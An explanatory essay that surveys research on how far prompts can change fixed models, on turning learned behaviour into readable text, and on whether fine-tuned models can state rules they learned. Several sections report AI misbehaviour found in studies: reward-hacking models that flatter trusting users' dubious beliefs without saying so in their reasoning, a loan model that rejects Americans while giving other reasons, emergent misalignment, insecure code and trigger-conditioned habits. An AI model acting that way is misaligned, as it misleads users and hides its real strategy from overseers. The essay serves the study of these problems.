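Much of perception is probably closer to the second kind. Beth Barnes uses huskies as an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, arguing that explaining dog breeds in words is probably much harder than showing somebody examples. A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, but so is a malamute, and telling them apart means weighing size, ears, tail and eye colour, none of which is decisive alone. Vocabulary is a purer case, because nothing about dogs would lead anyone to guess that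 the word for one in Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, is *bal*.

### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

Mathematicians can analyse exactly how a language model with fixed weights processes text. Current models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer has an attention step. In this step, every position in the text draws information from earlier positions, in proportions that add up to one.

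Petrov and colleagues (2023) worked out how a prefix, meaning anything placed before the input, can affect the attention step. If the prefix takes a share *a* of a word's attention, that word's attention to each word of the input falls to (1 − *a*) times what it was. The output of the step becomes (1 − *a*) times the old output, plus *a* times a contribution from the prefix. So if "tomato" attended most to "salad" before, it still attends to "salad" more than to any other word of the input, whatever the prefix is. Fine-tuning can change which word it attends to most.

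They tested the consequences on very small models. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order. After further training of all its weights, it could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a trained prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%. Another model had been trained on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without any indication of which one to perform, and it guessed among them. A suitable prefix raised its accuracy to at least 90% on any of the four.

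A deeper model with the same practice also learned from a prefix to sort the digits and then add one, a combination it had never seen, and got 93% right. It got only 1% right on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. The number of trained values doesn't explain this failure, because in a similar model a LoRA add-on learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach a completely new one.

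These prefixes were lists of numbers that an algorithm could adjust freely. Ordinary words are less flexible, so the same limits apply to them. The strict result covers only the first layer, but a prefix changes that layer's output, which changes what later layers attend to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that attention patterns shift further as the prefix gets longer, and disputes that fixed attention is why trained prefixes perform poorly. Petrov and colleagues left open how far their findings extend to large models. They did make one testable prediction, that a model would probably fail to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentences in its prompt.

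Other theorems seem to show that prompts can do far more. A few months later, the same three researchers showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a single attention step can approximate any continuous function if it has the right prefix. This is consistent with their earlier work because the network's fixed weights are chosen for the purpose. Hsu and Lai showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) that even a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate a wide class of functions. Their prefix makes the network imitate a classical statistical method that averages stored values, giving the most weight to those nearest the question. All the knowledge is in the prefix, but it is stored as numbers that don't correspond to any words.

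The number of possible prompts limits what a prompt made of real tokens can make a fixed model do. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a one-token prompt can put the model into at most 32,000 different states. If questions and answers are also one token long, there are 32,000 to the power of 32,000 ways to assign an answer to every question. To be able to select any one of these, a prompt would need at least 32,000 tokens, or about 48 pages, which is as long as a plain list of the answers.

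This limit does not apply to functions that a short program can compute. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program in a tiny language whose instructions include moving left or right along a tape, writing a 0 or a 1, and jumping to another line. The transformer runs the program one step at a time, recording each step in its written reasoning.

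The proof assumes a transformer built to run such programs, exact arithmetic, an idealised form of attention and as much written reasoning as the program needs. Without written reasoning the result would be false. The proof shows that text can carry any computable skill to a model designed for it, but gives no reason to expect the text to be short. For a skill learned by training, the only known program may be the network itself, and then the prompt would have to include the weights.

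Yu and colleagues studied transformers that were not designed around the prompt. They proved that, for any fixed transformer, a prompt much shorter than the required answer has little effect on the later part of that answer. If the prompt is long enough, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is roughly proportional to that of the answer can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. The theorem about long prompts does not establish how long a prompt must be to cause this problem in any actual model, and that length may exceed any prompt people use.

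*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) suggests what sets the limit by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities for the tasks it may face and updates them as it reads. On this view, a prompt is evidence about which task the model faces. Evidence can make an unlikely task highly probable, but it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, and some tasks require a change to the weights. The description length K is therefore small for tasks the model already gives a fair probability, and can be infinite for others.

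### Puzzles explained in words alone

People face the same problem when they write instructions for each other. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) turned 400 of these puzzles into a two-player game in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*.

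A describer saw a puzzle's example pairs and wrote down what to expect in the input, how big the output should be and how to make it. The researchers kept the description only if the describer could then solve the puzzle from it. A builder then tried to draw the answer, seeing only the description and a new grid. For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one builder drew the right grid from a description.

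Builders succeeded only about half the time on average, which shows how well an ordinary reader does with an ordinary description. The 88% figure comes closer to measuring whether a usable description exists, and the other 46 puzzles may have one that nobody wrote.

Acquaviva and colleagues also classified 532 phrases from successful descriptions. About equal numbers were direct instructions, remarks on which ideas were relevant, and checks that let builders see whether they had understood. Describers also often restated an instruction in other words. Much of the text therefore helped builders pick the right idea from those they already had, rather than stating the procedure. For example, builders already knew what it meant for one shape to bump into another, which a programmer would have had to define.

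ARC is a favourable case for written descriptions because each puzzle follows a rule, and the designer built the set around concepts that nearly everybody shares, such as objects and contact.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

A language has both rules and many arbitrary facts. Machine Translation from One Book, a test that Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published in 2024, measures how well models translate between English and Kalamang, which has almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a comprehensive grammar, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues found that models could learn to translate from such materials, which suggested that models could pick up a language by reading about it.

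A grammar book also contains example sentences with translations, and the original test did not separate these from the explanations. Aycock and colleagues gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could take in the entire book, and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with reference translations.

| Text in the prompt | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
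|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Adding 81,300 tokens of explanation to them made no real difference to translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but it also contained more of the words in the test sentences. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of these words that appeared in a prompt predicted its score, with or without explanations. When they laid the examples out neatly with word-by-word labels, the score into Kalamang rose to 33.7, almost as high as with the whole book.

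The explanations alone doubled the score, but that may also be due to vocabulary, since they mention Kalamang words in passing. The word list scored higher and was about a ninth as long. For Guarani, which the model already knew a little, explanations lowered the English-to-Guarani translation score from 26.6 to 19.3.

These results could mean that a grammar doesn't describe a language well, or that the model was bad at using grammars. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) leans towards the first explanation and suggests that translated sentences may model a language better than a grammar does. This must be partly right for vocabulary, because no rule can replace the word list.

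There is also evidence that models can struggle to apply a written description even when it is complete. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes tests with artificial languages whose formal rules fully determine the translation. The models got the rules and a sentence to translate, but no examples. They still had trouble with larger grammars and unfamiliar scripts.

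The form of the text and the task matter too. Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, taken from a standard database. At 68,400 tokens, the list was not much shorter than the explanations. Combined with the examples, it gave the best results of any prompt when Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. The book's author wrote it for linguists, not learners. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model by now, so its difficulty with explanations is weak evidence of how well the best current models would use them.

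The study also bears on Petrov and colleagues' prediction. With the book's sentence pairs, the word list and 400 further pairs in its prompt, Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 11.0 to 40.7. That is well short of fluency, but better than the failure they expected. They could reply that translating Kalamang combines skills the model already had, such as matching words and copying patterns. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to say in advance which tasks count as completely new.

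### Instructions found by search

A program, rather than a person with the skill, can write the instructions in a prompt. In prompt optimisation, a program searches for instructions that raise a model's score and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method in which a language model reads records of attempts at a task, describes what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. The paper compared this method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

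Across six tasks, GEPA's prompts beat the weight training by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as little as a thirty-fifth of the attempts. So for some tasks a text can improve a model as much as a round of training, though this doesn't show that text would keep up with longer training. A single written diagnosis can change the model's whole approach, whereas a score gives the training algorithm very little information about what to change. The results fit the view that prompts bring out existing skills, since the model could presumably already do most of what the new instructions asked. Coding agents already rely on similar instruction files, some of them written by models.

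A long prompt can also fit its training examples too closely. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length for success on those examples to carry over reliably to new cases. With too few examples, the prompt may just record the answers.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues used GEPA to put into words what a model might otherwise learn without stating it. They built three tasks with flawed scoring, so that a model could gain points by exploiting the flaw instead of doing what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. One scoring rule rewarded the model for agreeing with the dubious beliefs of users who had trusted its advice before, but not with those of sceptical users. In all three tasks, a model could exploit the flaw without working anything out in its written reasoning.

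Models that learned the tricks through reinforcement learning often did not mention them in their reasoning. In the task with trusting users, they very rarely wrote that they were treating those users differently. GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking usually stated the strategy in plain English. One told the model to look through its memory of the user, debunk the suspicion if the user checked facts with professionals, and validate it if the user followed advice blindly. The researchers could then delete such passages and keep the useful instructions, which reduced the hacking.

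The optimised prompt describes a strategy that works, and it passes a kind of transfer test because a model without the trick learns it by reading the prompt. That does not prove that the reinforcement-trained model uses the same strategy internally. Prompts also leave out whatever the reader already does. In an early version of one task, the model was supposed to criticise its own work but lost points for doing so. It often skipped the criticism even before any optimisation, so the prompt didn't need to mention this trick, and the researchers had to change the task to make it appear in the prompt.

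In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the score from reinforcement learning. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words, but they also think better search would close some of the gap. Showing GEPA examples of the trained model's behaviour helped, even when the examples left out the model's written reasoning, so at least part of the shortfall came from the search.

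### A readable text in place of a network

In 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed replacing what a network learns from its data with a readable text. He called the idea "learning the prior". A prior is a set of expectations about which patterns are likely, held before seeing the data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts Christiano's argument that ordinary training relies on the wrong prior and that this is a safety problem.

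Barnes illustrates the problem with a network trained on photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", a rule that fits those photographs as well as a description of the dog does. It will then fail on a husky standing on grass. A person would have found the rule implausible from the start.

Christiano's method looks for a text, z, such as a set of notes on recognising breeds. It scores each candidate by

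log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(label | picture, z) over all the training pictures.

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the notes. The second measures how well a person who takes the notes as true would predict the known labels. Because asking people about every candidate would take too long, models learn to imitate both judgements. Once the search has found the best notes, people use them to label some of the new pictures, and another model learns from those labels to label the rest as people would.

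The score involves the same trade-off as the rule with exceptions. In information theory, recording an outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Maximising the score therefore minimises the bits needed to record the text, in a code that gives shorter entries to more plausible texts, plus the bits needed to correct the reader's predictions.

The method works only if the notes, z, can hold what the network would have learned in a form people can use. Otherwise, people with the notes will predict worse than the network, and developers will be tempted to use the network anyway. Barnes calls this the biggest problem with using text. Writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long document, and what instructions would let a person predict how proteins fold is even less clear. Christiano himself later came to expect that notes good enough to compete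 would have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network.

Other trained models could help by finding the relevant passages in a text too long for anyone to read. Barnes also describes a compromise, in which z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect. She imagines a blind person labeling photographs. With text alone, they would have to follow instructions for processing each photograph pixel by pixel. With an annotated network, they could run the parts marked "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat" and reason from the results, without knowing how those parts work.

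The notes would then have to be true, which good predictions would not guarantee. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do as well on the training photographs as one labelled "snow". Barnes hopes people would notice the mistake by looking at how the parts connect, since a husky detector that ignores ears, tail and coat is not believable.

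## Can a language model state the rule or procedure it has learned?

A more direct way to get readable text out of a network is to ask for it. To test whether this works, researchers pick a rule, generate examples that follow it, and fine-tune a language model on the examples without stating the rule. They then usually start a new conversation without the examples and ask the model what it has learned. Because they picked the rule, they can check the answer. Models have passed this test for some rules and failed it completely for others that look no harder.

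### Learned dispositions

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues taught models new habits by example. One model learned from choices between a safe option and a gamble. The right answer was always the gamble, and no option was labeled "risky". Another model learned to write code with security holes. A third learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the player must steer the other person into saying a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves or revealing the game. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a model trained on gambles described its predisposition when choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

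*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. The gambling model's answers about itself matched its training every time, and the insecure coder's matched 82% of the time. In Make Me Say, the figures were 72% for the word "ring" and 68% for "spring".

Some questions were easier than others. A model that had only become more likely to produce words related to risk would pass "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The game is a better test because some of its questions asked for a definition of the secret word or a film title containing it, and those questions contain no hint of the answer.

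A model's self-reports can also change when its behaviour does. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff produced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then reversed it with further training (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, 2026). The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

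### Hidden cities and functions

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) hid facts, rather than habits, in a model's training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between well-known cities and five cities identified only by code names. One statement put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually narrows it down to two points, and a third distance picks one of them. No single statement identifies the city, and the researchers left out all well-known cities within 2,000 km of a hidden one.

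In a new conversation, without any written reasoning, the fine-tuned models correctly identified a code-named city, such as City 50337 for Paris, 56% of the time. They could also use what they had learned. When asked which food people commonly eat in the code-named city, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

A model that answered "Paris" to everything would be right about City 50337 without having learned anything about it. Treutlein and colleagues therefore also asked about the other code names and counted how often the same answer came up. The models gave an answer more often for the code name it belonged to than for the others.

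In another task, the models learned 19 arithmetic functions, each labeled with a random six-letter name. They saw, for example, that one function turned 19 into 6. From many such pairs, they had to work out that it divides by three and rounds down. They could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, including some with unusual constants, such as x + 883. They struggled with functions that multiply by one number and then add another.

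The coin task required the models to combine far more evidence. Each model was trained on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. The models seldom stated the bias correctly. But those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

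Code names seem to help, perhaps because they give the model something to attach the hidden fact to. When the researchers mixed two functions without naming either, GPT-3.5 reproduced the training data almost perfectly. It was poor at picking the two functions from a list of five, though better than chance.

GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, and it essentially failed on the cities. It was not allowed to reason in writing in either case. These results make it unlikely that the fine-tuned models recalled their training examples and worked out the answer when asked. It is more likely that training linked the code name to what the model already knew about Paris.

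### The weights behind a choice

A preference can be more detailed than a liking for risk. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height or floor area. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

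Suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes, with weights of +60 for natural light and −20 for floor area. A condo rated 0.9 for light and 0.5 for area scores 54 − 10 = 44. Another rated 0.4 for light and 0.9 for area scores 24 − 18 = 6, so Macbeth chooses the first.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to calculate the weights each model was applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

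| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after learning the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. The original models' reports show that common sense about condos is almost no help, because the weights were random. The fine-tuned models' reports therefore contain information about what those models learned, but they are rough. A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights.

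In the last step, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned from examples, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o. The best result Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights was about .80.

A correct report does not show how the model arrived at it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training may have taught the models to make certain choices and, as a side effect, to describe themselves in ways that match those choices, without introspection.

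### Following a rule without being able to state it

The clearest early failure to state a learned rule involved much simpler rules. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, to label five-word strings as true or false according to a rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". To check that the model followed this rule and not a similar one, they also altered the strings, for example by misspelling or translating the key word. On ten rules, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of both the ordinary and the altered strings correctly.

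Researchers asked GPT-3 to state the rule it had learned for labelling strings, and it gave no correct answers in 200 attempts. They would have accepted a different rule if it described the model's behaviour equally well. The prompt contained 32 labelled strings, and the researchers had found that a person needs only 16 to work out any of the rules. When GPT-3 had to choose between the right rule and a wrong one, it beat chance on only about half of the ten rules.

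Training GPT-3 on correct explanations of other rules barely helped. It still scored zero on seven of the ten rules and above 15% on only one.

With labelled strings in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three rules it classified best, compared with 7% for GPT-3. This shows that GPT-4 could find a rule that fits the labels, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 used that rule to classify the strings. It could have inferred the rule from the examples, as an observer would.

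### A table lookup with an unstated step

A wrong explanation is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the model really does. Emil Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, designed a task that gets round this difficulty, because it has a step that the model can hardly avoid. Here is an invented example. The prompt contains a table that gives each Greek letter a number:

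| Letter | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 8 | 12 | 5 |

It also contains a table that gives numbers a colour:

| Number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red | white | green | blue | yellow | black |

The model gets the pair γ δ and has to answer with a colour. To reach the correct answer, yellow, it looks up γ (12) and δ (5), subtracts the smaller number from the larger to get 7, and looks up 7 in the table of colours. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn that step from examples.

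It can't memorise that γ δ means yellow either, because both tables change every time. If γ is 6 and δ is 4 in the next example, the difference is 2, and the answer is whatever colour the new table gives for 2. A model that keeps answering correctly with new tables must therefore be computing the difference in some form. It does this in a single forward pass, without writing down 12, 5 or 7.

An account such as "I looked up both letters and then found the colour" would be true but incomplete, because a reader who had 12 and 5 would still not know what to do with them.

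Ryd and colleagues trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on this task and three others: sorting numbers in increasing order, solving chess puzzles, and playing a new board game called Hot Square Capture. They asked the models to justify individual answers and, except in chess, to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the explanations. The models improved at all four tasks, but they could correctly explain only sorting, and they did so unreliably. In one explanation, for example, a model said that the numbers were in alphabetical order.

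In the board game, each player has one piece on a 4×4 board and moves it one square at a time. A piece can capture the other only when it starts from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The trained models made up other rules, such as one about a hot square lying between the two pieces. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the table lookup, because 86% of the positions are draws with best play, and where several moves keep the draw, a model may be able to choose a good one without having learned the capture rule.

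The researchers also trained both models on the board game with reinforcement learning and let them reason in writing before each move. They expected this reasoning to become a clear account of the game. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules afterwards. gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules.

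*Do models say what they learn?* reports a similar result for an even simpler rule. The researchers rewarded Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, for approving loans to Canadians and rejecting Americans. It learned to do this about 99.5% of the time, but its written reasoning never attributed a decision to nationality. For a Canadian whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, it wrote that the deficit was a minor concern. For an otherwise identical American, it wrote that the risk of default was relatively high.

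The rule was obviously improper for a loan officer, which may have made the model less likely to write it down. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces occasionally, and this model rarely or never cited nationality at the start. The researchers did not ask the model directly what rule it had learned, so it might have done better on the kind of question that Betley and colleagues used.

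### Correct answers that were guesses

Ryd and colleagues also tried a version of the table lookup in which the model had to add the two numbers. The model often stated this rule correctly after training, but it gave the same answer at a similar rate before training. Its correct answers therefore don't show that it could report what it had learned, since addition is the obvious guess when a puzzle supplies two numbers and needs one.

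Suppose a model says "add them" in 40 of 100 conversations before it is trained to add and in 42 of 100 afterwards. Training barely changed how often it gives this answer, so it would probably also say "add them" if it had learned to subtract. Without the earlier count, the 42% could be mistaken for how often the model can state its rule.

The same doubt applies to the sorting task. Increasing order is the obvious guess, and the sorted list was already in the model's context when it justified an answer. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the weights at random, and Treutlein and colleagues avoided it by comparing code names. Of the successes above, the scores for Bozoukov and colleagues' models are the most open to this doubt, because they are reported without the untrained models' answers to the same questions.

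### Familiar concepts and traits of character

Guessing doesn't explain how a model could name Paris or describe Macbeth's preferences in condos. One explanation is that the model already had a concept for what it learned, along with words for it.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this inside Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. They fine-tuned one layer of the model on some of the tasks from Betley and Treutlein and their colleagues. In most cases, the training had nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. When they translated the vector from a model trained to avoid risk into the nearest words, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and "lowering", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

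They suggest that the model already represents caution internally and that training only has to strengthen this representation. Because the representation affects both what the model chooses and what it writes, the model then acts cautiously and describes itself as cautious. But the model has no existing concept for "find the numbers for two Greek letters, subtract the smaller from the larger and look up the colour", so it has to build that procedure from parts, and nothing connects the result to a description.

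This fits most of the results but not all. Subtraction and containing the word "lizard" are both familiar ideas, yet models that used these rules could not state them. How a model is trained also matters. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Gemma's layers on the same cities and functions, the model almost entirely lost the ability to say what they were, possibly because it fitted the training examples too closely.

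A habit that depends on a condition may also be harder to report than a general one. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to gamble only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model followed this rule almost perfectly on new cases, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger.

A reader who commented on Ryd and colleagues' study proposed a different explanation. A chatbot writes as a character, the helpful assistant, and training can change either that character or just a pattern in the text. Preferring gambles is a common personality trait, so the simplest way to learn the gambling examples is to give the assistant that trait, and the assistant would then also describe itself that way. Subtracting the numbers of Greek letters is hardly ever part of someone's character, so the model may learn it as a pattern without changing the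 assistant's character or what the assistant writes about itself.

The idea explains the self-ratings of the misaligned models, and perhaps Macbeth's preferences, since these also belong to a character. It doesn't explain City 50337, because being Paris is not a trait of the assistant, and familiarity explains that case better. Bozoukov and colleagues' results also count against any general ability to describe oneself. The steering vectors for gambling and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and adding one of them had little effect on reports about the other habit.

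### Training that damages speech about the task

A model may also have lost the ability to talk about a task while learning to do it. This happened with chess, the task on which Ryd and colleagues trained their models longest. gpt-oss-20b became less able to write intelligibly about the game, and the models tended to answer questions about chess with moves. Without ordinary conversations mixed into the training, they could not explain their moves at all. Such a failure reveals little about what a model can report, because the model can no longer discuss the subject.

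Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, measured how much training harmed a model's ability to state its rule, in a task where the model could otherwise still answer in words. He trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training never mentioned the ban. Some copies learned from corrected recipes, and others through reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving out the five ingredients.

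| | Before training | Corrected recipes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists without any banned item | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Lists for a professional chef with at least one banned item | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The trained models named fewer of the banned ingredients than the original model, which had no ban to report and could only have been guessing. As the last row shows, the trained models had also stopped mentioning garlic and butter when asked what a professional chef would use. This suggests that they learned to suppress the five names in any context, which would make it hard for them to list those names as ingredients they avoid. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to 900 recipes didn't help.

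The models still did well when Agarwal asked which ingredients they would personally use. Their answers predicted what their recipes would leave out with 88% accuracy, compared with 77% for a forecast based only on how often each ingredient was missing. But listing ingredients is close to doing the task again. An observer can work out the ban by comparing lists, even though the model cannot state it.

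Suppression doesn't always have this effect. The models that played Make Me Say had also learned to keep a word out of their conversations, yet most of their answers identified it. Perhaps they could still identify the word because the game requires the player to steer the conversation towards it, whereas nothing in the recipe training rewarded the model for keeping track of butter.

### Larger models and models that reason

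Most of the failures come from small or old models. Another reader objected that Ryd and colleagues had tested only two small models, and he suspected that reasoning models might do much better. He was partly mistaken, because one of the two, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model, as he acknowledged after the author pointed it out. But it is far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

There is some evidence that larger models are better at stating the rules they have learned. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which Treutlein and colleagues compared them. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student paper, describes a test in which models inferred a rule such as "green or yellow" from labelled objects in the prompt. Two large Llama models, with 70 and 405 billion weights, stated the rules better than GPT-4. Small models classified the objects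 well when that was their only task, but did badly when they also had to state the rule.

Stating a rule and using it also tend to go together in newer models. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models on text games with hidden rules, and the models that described the rules better generally played more efficiently. The correlation was .54, compared with .85 for people. A model could sometimes succeed by reusing examples it had already seen, without finding the rule. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that leading reasoning models were better than open models at using a structure, such as points along a line, that they had to infer from a long sequence in the prompt.

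Except for the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, these results concern rules that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. A reasoning model can reread those examples and test one idea after another. After fine-tuning, it can no longer reread the examples, because all that remains of them is the change to its weights.

Making a model larger may not be enough for it to describe learned behaviours of that kind. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, to have habits such as always choosing the cheapest home. When asked about their behaviour, the models described the habit less than 10% of the time at every size. The researchers then used many models with known habits to train a LoRA add-on that would get a model to describe its own. With the add-on, models described habits that were not in its training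 38% of the time at the smallest size and 77% at the largest.

A model that can't describe its habit may still have enough information in its weights for a correct description, and larger models benefit more from training to report their habits. However, the researchers created most of these habits by giving a model a written instruction and training on its answers, so a short description existed from the start. A procedure that a model developed on its own may not have a short description.

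None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a leading reasoning model to follow an unfamiliar procedure and then asking the model to describe it. Unlike GPT-3, such a model could make up two tables, answer a few pairs without reasoning, and then study its answers until it noticed that 12 and 5 had led to the colour for 7. Its description could be correct and useful, but anyone else with access to the model could have found it the same way.

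Caleb Biddulph's optimised prompts find a rule by search, without asking a trained model for it. In the comments on Ryd and colleagues' post, he suggested a follow-up in which researchers would teach a model various tasks and then train it to write instructions that let an untrained copy of itself do them. The copy's score would show whether the instructions contain the missing step, so no judge would have to decide whether they sound right.

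## Which of a model's internal representations can it report, and which work without report?

Ryd and colleagues' models could not state the subtraction in the table lookup, although their activations must have contained the difference. Perhaps only part of an activation is in a form that a model can put into words, and the rest affects its behaviour without being reportable.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They developed a way to find the part of an activation that a model can put into words, then altered or deleted that part to see which abilities changed. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. They number its layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through.

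### The Jacobian lens

At the end of a forward pass, a language model multiplies its final activation by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same table to an activation from an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest. This method, the logit lens, works well in the last layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones, where the network represents the same concepts differently.

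The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for that difference:

1. Researchers run the model on a text and pick one activation, at layer ℓ and position t.
2. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in that activation would change each number in the final activations, at the same position and at every later one. If raising a number by 0.01 raises one of the final numbers by 0.03, the rate is 3. The table of all these rates is the Jacobian.
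3. They average the rates over many positions and 1,000 texts, which leaves a single table, J_ℓ, for each layer.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ. The result estimates what that activation tends to contribute to the final layer.
5. They apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, with h for an activation and W for the table that scores the tokens:

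J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

The averaging separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. An activation that represents a spider pushes the model towards "8" in a question about legs, and might push it towards "web" in a story about a cellar. These effects depend on the text, so they should mostly average out over a thousand texts, while the tendency to mention a spider at some point should remain.

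An older method, the tuned lens, trains a table for each layer to predict the model's output. It predicts the next token much better than the J-lens, but this makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. On a prompt with Mars as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward.

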